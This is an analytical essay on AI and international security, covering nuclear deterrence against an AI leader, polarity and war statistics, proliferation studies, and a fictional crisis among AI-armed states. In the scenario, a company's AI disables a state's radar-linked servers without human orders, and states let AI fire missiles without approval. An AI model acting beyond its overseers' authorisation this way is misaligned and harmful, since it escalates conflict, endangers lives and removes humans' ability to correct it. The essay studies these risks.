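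The leader might also choose not to attack, because it could doubt that an attack would work or fear losing valuable trade if the attack failed. It might not know it is leading. A holder that suspects a rival is secretly ahead has good reason to work on its own defence first, and this suspicion is more likely when there are many developers. More developers would probably also shorten the lag between the first and the second.

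In this model, the follower starts to build its defence only when it has advanced AI, but nuclear powers built theirs decades ago. If they can still use their weapons to retaliate against a country with much better AI, they are protected however long the lag is.

### Why nuclear retaliation limits a leader

Fearon argues in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that no amount of economic growth lets a country safely conquer a rival with a secure nuclear force. North Korea has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

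Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. Nuclear weapons turn it into an auction, won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one seeking more influence abroad. To dominate such a government, a leader in AI would have to take away its ability to retaliate.

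Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote about this problem for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, they described three ways an attacker could prevent retaliation. It could destroy every enemy weapon at once (what strategists call a "splendid first strike"), cut the enemy's leaders off from their forces, or build defences good enough to stop the missiles that survived.

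### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes adding laser satellites, which could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow any submarines found.

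Defenders could respond with cheap countermeasures, such as playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon also relays a suggestion that, if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

Russia and China also keep nuclear missiles on large trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, so using AI to process them could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. Russia and China can hide the trucks under netting, build decoys or drive faster, even if their AI is worse than the attacker's.

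In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, the Yale political scientist Bracken (2026) argues that AI combined with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space can now track submarines, missiles and other moving targets that nobody could follow reliably until recently. Bracken compares this to an insurance company's phone app that can tell from the driving whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. Bracken thinks better tracking has already given a large advantage to the side doing the searching, but expects such advantages to be short-lived because rivals copy or counter them.

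Tracking many weapons is also far easier than tracking all of them. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker will miss three on average, and its chance of destroying them all is only about 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 300, it would need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent for each weapon. In practice, the outcomes would not be independent, because one successful decoy might save dozens of weapons and missing a single submarine could spare as many as 200 warheads.

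Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. Most academics who study the subject think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's arsenal would be pointless, because the other 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. According to Winter-Levy, the American government has long disagreed and tries to be able to limit the damage, since losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A leader who thought this way might use an imperfect first-strike capability to make threats, even without planning to attack. AI could therefore weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect strike possible.

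### Command systems and missile defence

Cyberattacks on command systems are the hardest threat to assess, because outsiders do not know the weaknesses of these secret networks. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some states' command bunkers are deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An attacker would also struggle to test its malware beforehand, since breaking into the real network could look like the start of a war.

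Missile defence is very expensive. A long-range missile from Russia or China takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and it can release decoys that cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Winter-Levy says a system now under discussion in the United States might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. A country that feared losing its deterrent could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance.

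### Fearon's threats and responses

People who expect superintelligence to overcome such defences can always imagine a further ability. Fearon illustrates this with an exchange of threats and responses.

| What the AI might do | Fearon's response |
|---|---|
| Hack into a rival's nuclear command system and take control | Disconnect the system from outside networks much more rigorously |
| Brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, or the country's leaders | No clear answer, but nuclear weapons might then not be even a top-five problem |
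| Build a perfect missile defence | Deliver the bombs some other way, for instance by smuggling |
| Detect and prevent all smuggling | "That would really be something." |

Fearon argues that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no sensible way to choose a policy. The only rational course would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

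Fearon prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do, or would find very difficult. It could not predict a random choice. If a general picks a route of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, the AI could not work out the result before the order goes out. The coin obeys the laws of physics, but the AI would lack the information to calculate how it will land.

Complexity sets a similar limit. Whether a war will break out in two years depends on a vast number of small events that nobody can observe. A first strike also depends on thousands of uncertain steps that must all go right within minutes. AI could simulate these steps, but it would have to guess at much of what the enemy had hidden.

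A first strike also can't be tested. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it work every day, but a disarming attack on Russia would happen only once. An American president would have to start a nuclear war based on an AI system's estimate that the attack had a high chance of success, with no record of similar attacks to check the estimate against. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such an estimate without question.

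Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, he draws on theoretical computer science to argue that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers, and that defenders can make the problem harder by adding decoys. Winter-Levy is not sure the problem is quite that hard. Intractability results often concern the worst case, and an attacker might only need a good approximate answer to an easier version. The practical argument about decoys and missing information is stronger.

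Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a perfect strategist will sometimes lose in war, because competent opponents avoid being predictable. Germany took a gamble when it attacked France in 1940. If the French and British had realised sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. AI might have identified the attack as Germany's best option, but the attack could still have failed.

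### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that nuclear deterrence has survived more because missile defense is expensive than because it is physically difficult. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt trying to match the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford huge numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices for its missiles. Its lead in economic growth could thus let it escape retaliation.

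The argument is plausible, but its numbers do not support a complete reversal. In Pimpale's example, interceptors become cheap enough after a 100-fold drop in price, from $10 million to $100,000. The predicted tenfold drop would only bring the price to $1 million, the same as a missile's. A defender might also need several interceptors for each missile, and decoys would increase that number.

Pimpale supports the cost forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. AI might be able to do most of this work. If all of it became free, 31 to 51 per cent of the companies' costs would remain, a reduction by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper manufacturing and components.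 Pimpale thinks this is possible because the price of many components mostly reflects research and testing. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand.

The lagging country could respond by building more weapons, sabotaging the leader's AI or offering a treaty. Pimpale thinks more weapons would help only in the short term, sabotage would have to come early, and the leader would have no incentive to sign a treaty that only helped its rival. But the leader would need years to deploy thousands of satellites and interceptors, and its rivals would see them going up. Unless it kept growing, a four-month lead in AI would run out long before the leader finished.

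If AI suddenly allowed the United States to locate Chinese missile launchers by better analyzing images it already had, China might not find out for some time. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI creates such advantages faster than other states can adapt to them. The United States had some success in tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. That advantage was never enough for a first strike that would have prevented Soviet retaliation, but a very rapid improvement in AI could create a larger advantage before anyone noticed.

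### Can anyone know what superintelligence could not do?

Rendall and colleagues object that humans trying to work out whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla might reasonably conclude that no human is strong enough to be a threat, because it has no concept of a gun. Fearon doubts the value of defining something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. Before modern medicine, almost nobody could have imagined a virus, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

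This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that nuclear deterrence will survive superintelligence might still think the other 5 per cent deserves a lot of attention. But none of this is evidence that a disarming strike is likely. Some of Fearon's limits apply however clever the attacker is, since it still has to get its information from somewhere and its machines still have to reach their targets.

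The uncertainty also affects a government considering an attack. If its leaders cannot understand how the AI's plan works, they have to trust the AI's competence and loyalty before they risk their own cities. That is a strong reason for caution while humans make the decision, but it offers less protection if leaders have come to trust AI completely or if the AI itself is in control.

Even a state that could disarm every rival might not be able to rule the world. Lalwani and Winter-Levy note that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. The comparisons are imperfect because the United States was never willing to use all its power, and AI might make it much easier to police a conquered country. But they do show that a technological lead is further from complete domination than the term "decisive strategic advantage" suggests.

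### Holders without nuclear weapons

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could all hold transformative AI without any way to destroy an attacker's cities. A leading holder could therefore coerce most of the world without having a decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia.

Having their own transformative AI would give these countries some protection. Fearon expects AI to favour defence in conventional war when both sides have it, because better targeting makes it more dangerous for an attacker to cross open ground. But a country that adopts a new technology first can gain territory before its opponent adapts, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Six months' warning might matter little to a nuclear power, but it could determine whether a non-nuclear country had enough drones and air defences in time.

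Weisiger thinks even a large lead would not guarantee easy victories. Ukraine and Russia have countered each other's drones with jamming and nets. An AI-equipped army would also have to keep replacing the machines it lost, and it would have less of an advantage over a modern army without AGI than over a backward one. After winning, it would still have to govern a hostile population, and the United States failed to govern Iraq and Afghanistan as it wished.

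Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed in the recent war on Iran, even with the help of AI. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so a country can frustrate a stronger opponent without them. But it needs them to make an attack as dangerous for the attacker as for itself, and Iran could not deter the bombing.

Holders without nuclear weapons can make themselves safer in a few ways. Fearon recommends that the United States and its partners protect their conventional missiles the way nuclear powers protect their nuclear ones, by keeping them on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. A country with enough missiles protected this way could still hit back after a surprise attack, though it could not threaten as much destruction as a nuclear power. It could also build nuclear weapons, but it would then risk an attack like those on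 the reactors in Iraq and Syria.

Many countries would rather rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. This works best when the country that pulls ahead is the ally's enemy. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for nuclear protection, so they would have little protection of their own if the United States pulled ahead.

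## Are international systems with many powers more prone to war?

If nuclear retaliation keeps any one holder of transformative AI from dominating the rest, several strong powers will have to coexist. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a world with several great powers is more prone to war than a world with two.

### Two great powers or many

In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued that wars become less frequent and less intense as the number of independent powers grows. With only two powers, every dispute sets the same sides against each other, and each comes to see the other as its enemy. With several, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another. For example, Saudi Arabia and the United States disagreed about Israel during the Cold War, but both wanted to keep radical socialism out of the Arab world.

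Deutsch and Singer's second argument is that a government must concentrate on a rival before it will start an arms race or a war with it, and that more powers leave less attention for each rival. A government that divides its attention evenly can give each rival half if there are three powers, but only a ninth if there are ten, which may be too little to sustain a serious conflict. But governments do not divide their attention evenly. Germany had many countries to watch in 1914 and still planned its war around two of them, France and Russia.

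Waltz took the opposite view in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964). He argued that two superpowers watch each other constantly, so each is less likely to misjudge what the other will do. They can also restrain their allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz agreed that more powers would divide a government's attention, but thought this would lead to mistakes. Waltz (2000) argued that competition among many powers is more complicated because each is less certain of the others' strength. A rival's AI is difficult to measure, which would make this uncertainty worse.

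Both sides used "stability" loosely. Deutsch and Singer meant that no country becomes dominant, most countries survive, and there are no large wars. Waltz at first used it to mean both peace and the survival of the two-power system, but later dropped peace from the definition. A system can be stable in Waltz's later sense even if its members fight many wars.

### Allies who drag each other into war

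Alliances can turn one quarrel into a general war. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) examines two opposite mistakes that Waltz had attributed to systems with many powers. One is "chain-ganging", in which a country follows a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. Germany backed Austria-Hungary in 1914 partly because it would otherwise have been alone in the middle of Europe. The other is "buck-passing", in which each country leaves someone else to stop an aggressor. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead.

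The theory is not much use if it can explain both too much fighting and too little, so Christensen and Snyder added leaders' beliefs about the offence-defence balance. Before 1914, European leaders wrongly thought that attack had the advantage, so they feared an ally might collapse within weeks unless others helped at once. In the 1930s, they wrongly thought that defence had the advantage, so it seemed safe to let an ally fight alone for a while.

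Holders of transformative AI could make the same mistakes. If they believed that a fast AI attack would decide a war, they might support an ally unconditionally, even a reckless one. If they trusted their defences too much, they might let an aggressor defeat its neighbours one at a time. Superpowers are less likely to make either mistake because they do not need allies to survive.

### Is one dominant power more peaceful?

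The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a system with one great power should be peaceful, because nobody can hope to defeat that power and it can settle quarrels among the others. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro agreed that such a system rules out war between great powers, but pointed out that other wars remain possible. A weak country that defies the dominant power has no rival great power to protect it, so it may arm itself out of fear, which gives the dominant power a reason to attack. If the dominant power withdraws from world affairs, other countries may fight among themselves.

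Monteiro counted interstate wars that involved at least one great power. The last row of the table shows how often such wars began worldwide, based on the same counts.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of great powers | 6.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of its years that the average great power spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
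| Such wars per 100 years of being a great power | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Such wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

The average great power was only slightly more likely to go to war in the multipolar period than during the Cold War. But there were three times as many great powers, so wars involving them began almost four times as often. Similarly, if more actors held transformative AI, the world could have more wars even if each holder behaved no worse than before.

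These figures are weak evidence about polarity. The bipolar period had only three such wars, and it was also the first period with nuclear weapons. The unipolar figures cover one country, the United States, over 22 years. Still, they suggest that sole possession of transformative AI might not bring peace even after every rival had given up, particularly for countries without nuclear weapons.

### Why the statistical studies disagree

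Some studies disagree because they measure different things. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) separated two meanings of "bipolar" that earlier writers had often combined. Power is bipolar when two countries are much stronger than the rest, and alliances are bipolar when most countries belong to one of two hostile blocs. During the Second World War, the alliances were bipolar but power was spread among several countries. Wayman studied the major powers from 1815 to 1965 at roughly five-year intervals and found almost no correlation between the two measures.

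Wayman counted power as multipolar when the two strongest countries held less than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. This was true 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the major powers' wars began in those years, so wars were no more frequent than usual. But three-quarters of the wars that began under multipolar power were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of those that began under bipolar power.

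Alliances showed a different pattern. When the major powers' alliances became less divided into blocs, less war followed in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.56), but more war followed in the nineteenth. Wayman suggests that countries that expected a war may have left their blocs to keep their options open, which would make loose alliances a sign of danger rather than its cause. If the twentieth-century pattern holds for AI, several holders of transformative AI would be safer with overlapping alliances than divided into two blocs.

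Results are just as mixed on the related question of whether war is less likely when countries are equally strong. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) lists studies that found equal power safer, others that found unequal power safer, and others that found no significant relationship. One study found that equality was safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth.

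Powell offers a possible explanation. In his model, two countries bargain over territory, and each is unsure how willing the other is to fight. What matters is the gap, g, between a country's chance of winning a war and the share of the territory it already has. If each country thinks the other's cost of war could be anything from nothing to the value of the whole territory, the chance of war is:

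g − g², for gaps up to one half, and 25 per cent for larger gaps

Suppose two countries each hold half of the territory, but one would win a war with probability 0.8. The gap between that country's chance of winning and its share of the territory is 0.3, so the chance of war is 21 per cent. If it held 80 per cent of the territory instead, the chance of war would be zero, even though the two countries would be very unequal. Most studies do not account for how territory is divided, so they may fail to distinguish dangerous inequality from safe inequality.

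The model has only two countries, and their strength does not change while they bargain. Still, it suggests that a new holder of transformative AI is most dangerous when its power has grown much faster than its territory or influence, regardless of how many others already have it.

The number of powers also cannot explain why some multipolar periods were much calmer than others. Europe had several great powers throughout the nineteenth century, yet it was unusually peaceful by European standards. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon argues that war has been less frequent when attack had a greater advantage, the reverse of what most scholars expect. If Fearon is right, AI that favoured attack would not necessarily make wars more common, though it could still make them more destructive.

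### Would more nuclear states make the world safer?

The spread of nuclear weapons is the closest precedent for the spread of transformative AI. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Waltz argued that slow nuclear proliferation would make war less likely. He reasoned that leaders can start a conventional war because they wrongly expect to win quickly and with few losses, but can hardly misjudge what a nuclear war would do to their cities. He also argued that a small country needs only a second-strike capability to deter an enemy, not an arsenal as large as the enemy's.

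This view is consistent with Waltz's belief that two great powers were safer than many. He objected to many powers because he thought they would misjudge each other's strength. A secure nuclear force makes such errors less important, because a country that can expect to lose several cities does not need to know exactly how strong its enemy is.

The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that military organisations, rather than perfectly rational states, control nuclear weapons. Officers may favour preventive war more than civilian leaders do, and may follow habits that leave their forces exposed. In the 1950s, for instance, the US Air Force relied on vulnerable overseas bases for its bombers until civilian analysts pressed it to change. A new nuclear state with a military government may have no civilians with enough power to press for such changes.

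Sagan also collected near-accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Waltz could reply that the incident did not lead to war, but each new nuclear state adds another organisation that can make such mistakes.

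### Testing the nuclear peace

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Rauchhaus tested the hypothesis with yearly data on pairs of countries from 1885 to 2000. The study used a form of logistic regression, which estimates how various factors change the odds of an event, and controlled for other influences on conflict, such as distance, trade and democracy.

Pairs of states were far less likely to fight a war if both had nuclear weapons, but more likely to if only one did. Pairs in which both had them also took more risks in smaller disputes. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither wants a nuclear war, each may feel safer using limited force. In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear states, attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days without starting a full-scale war.

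In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller challenged the main result of Rauchhaus's earlier analysis, which implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. The figure was absurdly large because Rauchhaus's data included no wars between two nuclear states, and his method cannot produce a meaningful estimate when an outcome never occurs in one group.

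Bell and Miller used methods better suited to such data and found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war with each other, nor significantly more or less likely to have smaller conflicts. Pairs with one nuclear state had more small conflicts but not more wars, apparently because countries take on wider interests after they get nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons may affect the risk of war even if the estimated effect is not statistically significant, because there are few pairs of nuclear states and wars are rare. Suppose that pairs of nuclear states had accumulated 900 pair-years, and that without nuclear weapons they would have fought about one war per 1,000 pair-years. They would still have had about a 41 per cent chance of avoiding war by luck. The results can also depend heavily on how researchers classify a single event. For example, the Correlates of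 War project, a standard source of data on wars, counts the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil as a war.

The record is therefore consistent with Waltz's claim but does not prove it. The evidence is weakest about a rapid spread to dozens of countries, which has never happened and which Waltz did not recommend.

### Three nuclear powers

The growth of China's arsenal has renewed interest in three-way rivalries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads, Russia 4,300 and the United States 3,700. Krepinevich (2022), in *The New Nuclear Age*, argued that if China caught up, the three countries could not each have parity with the other two combined. If each had 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit that the last US-Russian arms treaty set for each side, any two working together would have 3,100 against the third's 1,550.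 If the third built 3,100 to match them, each of the others would face 4,650.

*The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* (Glaser, Acton and Fetter, 2023) argues that the United States can deter both countries without parity if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate against both. This limits how many weapons each side needs. There may be no similar limit on how much AI a country needs, because more AI workers could keep improving its weapons and economy. Three powers with transformative AI could therefore find it harder than three nuclear powers to decide that they had enough.

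According to an older argument, three equally strong powers should be peaceful. If A attacks B, C has to help B, because C would otherwise face a much stronger A alone. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to attack.

Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, doubts that three powers would stay at peace, because any two of them can join forces to destroy the third. He studied three-power systems in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and in China in the third and sixth centuries AD. In these systems, a war that involved most of the great powers and could threaten their survival began every 19 years on average. Using data from other periods, he puts the average at one such war every 35 years in systems with two great powers and one every 39 years in systems with more than three.

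The comparison rests on only nine wars in 174 years. If such wars happen at random, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one every 10 years to one every 42, a range that includes both of the other figures. None of these ancient states had nuclear weapons, and the Chinese states were fighting to reunify a country. Still, in all three cases, when one power began to collapse, at least one of the others rushed to seize its territory. Holders of AI might also become more dangerous to each other when one of them is in trouble, a possibility that theories about rising powers can leave out.

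### Ten holders and 45 pairs

Consider a race between two countries that has a 10 per cent chance of ending in war. Now suppose that ten countries hold transformative AI instead, forming 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If each pair has the same chance of war, q, and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one war is:

1 − (1 − q)⁴⁵

The total chance of war is 10 per cent when the risk per pair, q, is about 0.23 per cent. Wide access would therefore have to make the average pair about 43 times less likely to fight than the original two. If it reduced the risk only tenfold, to 1 per cent per pair, the total chance of war would be 36 per cent.

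However, most pairs of countries have no reason to fight. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, including Britain and France, Israel and India, and many others without a serious quarrel. Perhaps seven pairs have a rivalry that could plausibly lead to war. The result depends heavily on how many such pairs there are:

| Pairs that might fight | Risk per pair that gives a 10 per cent total |
|---|---|
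| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1.5% |
| 45 | 0.23% |

Some statistical studies have given every pair the same weight. Wayman criticises a count of alliance groups by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita in which Finland and Mongolia formed one group in 1960. Adding this group to ten others raised the number of possible group pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. For the same reason, the number of AI holders is a poor guide to the risk of war unless it is also known which of them are enemies.

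The pairs are not independent either. In 1914, a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia led Germany, Russia, France and Britain to fight within about a week. Suppose again that each of the 45 pairs has a 1 per cent chance of war. If the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one war is 36 per cent, but most of these wars would involve only two countries. If the pairs all go to war together or not at all, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but the war would involve all ten countries. Alliances can therefore make wars rarer but much worse.

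The number of wars is also a poor measure of safety when some would be much larger than others. A higher chance of regional wars might be acceptable if it came with a lower chance of war between the United States and China.

### How different is AI from nuclear weapons?

The nuclear precedent is useful only where AI has similar effects. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* points out that, unlike with a nuclear bomb, an AI system could attack precisely chosen targets without revealing its presence, and a government could copy it at almost no cost and test it in secret.

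| | Nuclear weapons | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Other countries can detect tests and often find the plants | Data centres are visible, but a system's abilities may not be |
| Copying | Each bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium | Copies are almost free, but running many needs a lot of chips |
| Civilian use | Reactors produce power, but the bombs have no everyday use | The same system can run a business and attack a network |
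| Ability to deter | Retaliation would be unmistakable and devastating | Retaliation may be uncertain or hard to trace |

Nuclear weapons spread slowly because a country had to make or acquire enriched uranium or plutonium for every bomb. In more than eighty years, only ten countries have built them, and South Africa gave up its weapons. An open-weight AI model can reach far more countries in a day. Civilian demand also makes AI harder to restrict, because a government that keeps it from its armed forces may have to keep it from hospitals and factories too.

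The largest difference is in deterrence. A country can show that it has a nuclear bomb without making the bomb less dangerous, but if it shows how its AI would break into an enemy's network, the enemy can fix the weakness. Governments therefore have a reason to hide the abilities that would frighten their rivals most. A victim may also not know whom to punish for an attack that looks like an ordinary failure. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* describes a scenario in which such rivals avoid open war but constantly sabotage each other in small, hard-to-detect ways.

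Bracken expects the world to become more dangerous over the next 15 years, partly because advanced technology is spreading to countries that rarely had it before. New military technology also performs unpredictably at first, which makes it hard to judge who is ahead. Waltz originally had a similar worry about systems with many powers, but he saw a remedy in nuclear weapons that AI alone does not provide.

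## How could a crisis among many AI-armed states get out of hand?

Arva and Borea are fictional neighbouring states that have nuclear weapons and claim the same strait. Corin, a third nuclear power, must defend Arva under a treaty. Dorn has no allies and would gain trade and influence if Arva and Borea weakened each other. Halden is a company based in Corin whose AI defends ports, banks and power grids in many countries. All five hold transformative AI, and none of the three nuclear powers wants a war.

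### A blackout with several suspects

One night the power fails at Borea's largest naval port, and patients die in the local hospital. Engineers find malware that resembles tools Arva's spies have used.

Suppose Borea's analysts had started with a 60 per cent chance that Arva caused the blackout, 10 per cent for Dorn and 30 per cent for an ordinary fault. The hostile software rules out a fault. Arva would probably try to hide its tools, so it might leave recognisable traces in 40 per cent of such attacks. If Dorn wanted to frame Arva, it might leave them 80 per cent of the time. The chance that Arva is guilty is then:

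(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 75 per cent

The traces count against Arva, but the chance that Dorn did it has risen faster, from 10 to 25 per cent. If three countries had Dorn's motive and skill, and each started with a 10 per cent chance of being responsible, the chance that Arva did it would be only 50 per cent. Dorn planted the traces in this story, but if only Arva and Borea had transformative AI, nobody else could have planted such convincing ones.

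### Two governments that both expect to win

Borea demands that Arva withdraw its patrols from the strait. Arva is innocent and refuses. Their chances of settling depend partly on how each expects a war to go, and neither can count the other's AI systems the way it can count missiles.

Suppose the stakes match the earlier bargaining example: the strait is worth $100 and a war would cost each side $20. A deal was possible there because both sides saw an even chance of winning. If Arva and Borea each put their own chance at 75 per cent, each insists on at least $55, and no division of $100 can give them both that much. With a and b again as the two sides' costs, and p as each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, bargaining fails when:

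p(Arva) + p(Borea) − 1 > a + b

Here the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.4. Fear of nuclear retaliation would make the right side far larger, but a government may believe it can keep a fight over a strait small.

### A company's AI joins in

In a limited reprisal, Borea disrupts the computers of a port in Arva. Halden's AI defends that port. Within seconds it traces the intrusion to servers in Borea and disables them, as Halden's contract with the port allows. Those servers also carry data from Borea's coastal radars. Nobody in Corin's government ordered the AI to disable them, and Halden's managers learn of it 20 minutes later.

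Borea's officers know only that they lost their radar just after a strike on Arva, and that a company from Corin, which has promised to defend Arva, caused the loss. A surprise attack could begin the same way. Corin denies responsibility, but it would also do so if it had used the company to attack. Borea has a military hotline to Corin but none to Halden.

### Less time, and more reason to let machines decide

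Arva fears another blow and moves its missile trucks out of their garages, where Borea could easily destroy them. Borea's warning system, which now has less data, reports a possible attack. A missile from Arva could arrive in ten minutes, but Borea's officers need five minutes to check the report and its leaders need another ten to confer. Borea therefore allows its AI to fire conventional missiles without approval if it detects an attack. Arva learns of this and does the same. Each state is trying to protect itself, but these steps leave both with less time to correct a mistake.

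Speakers at a forum on banning nuclear weapons warned in late 2026 that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that AI speeds up decisions and improves warning of an attack, but also adds weaknesses that could lead to accidental nuclear escalation.

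Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to be cautious about delegating to AI. An AI system may absorb human biases because it learns partly from human data, an enemy may be able to manipulate it, and officials in a hurry may trust it too much. They also cite an argument that an AI programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

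### An ally and a forged order

Corin's leaders believe an AI-led attack could defeat their ally Arva within days. Like Germany with Austria-Hungary in 1914, they feel they cannot wait to find out whether their ally is in the right, so they send aircraft. Borea had expected to survive a war against Arva alone. Now that it faces two nuclear powers, it has more reason to fear that its weapons would not survive a first strike, which gives it more reason to use them early.

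Dorn now releases a forged recording in which Corin's defence minister orders an attack on Borea's submarines. Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could enable large-scale deception, including by third parties. Borea's leaders are still arguing about the recording when some of Corin's aircraft turn towards the coast. Borea's AI classifies this as an attack and fires.

Even then, Corin could pull back and Borea could admit the error. Five things also had to go wrong in the story: Borea blamed the wrong country, the talks failed, Halden's AI hit the radars, both sides handed decisions to machines, and Corin intervened. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of happening, all five would happen after only about 3 per cent of such blackouts. The true figure could be higher, because each failure in the story made the next more likely. A crisis could also grow in many other ways.

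### What more holders add

Even with only two rivals, each can misjudge the other's strength, have little warning of an attack and feel pressure to delegate decisions to AI. A company's AI can also cause trouble between two states. But an outsider can provoke a war between two others only if at least three actors hold transformative AI, and a war can spread to allies only if the rivals have allies who are able to fight.

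Opportunities for provocation grow much faster than the number of holders. Five holders form ten pairs, and each pair has three outsiders that might try to start a war between the two, which makes 30 combinations. The table also shows the chance of at least one false alarm during a 30-day crisis, assuming that each holder's warning system raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, independently of the others.

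| | 2 holders | 5 holders | 10 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that could fight | 1 | 10 | 45 |
| Combinations of a pair and an outsider | 0 | 30 | 360 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 45% | 78% | 95% |

Most outsiders would lose from a war and do not want to provoke one. Many holders would also stay out of any particular crisis, and their false alarms would matter less. The danger therefore grows more slowly than the opportunities for error that the figures measure.

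Having more actors with advanced AI can also help contain a crisis. If only Arva and Borea had it, no neutral government could check Borea's evidence about the blackout. If several others had it too, one that both sides trusted might examine the software and publish its findings before Borea retaliated.

### How AI could calm the same crisis

Better AI might have ended the crisis on the first night. Borea's analysts could have used it to compare the software with millions of other samples and find signs of forgery. AI could also have warned Halden that the servers it was about to disable carried radar data.

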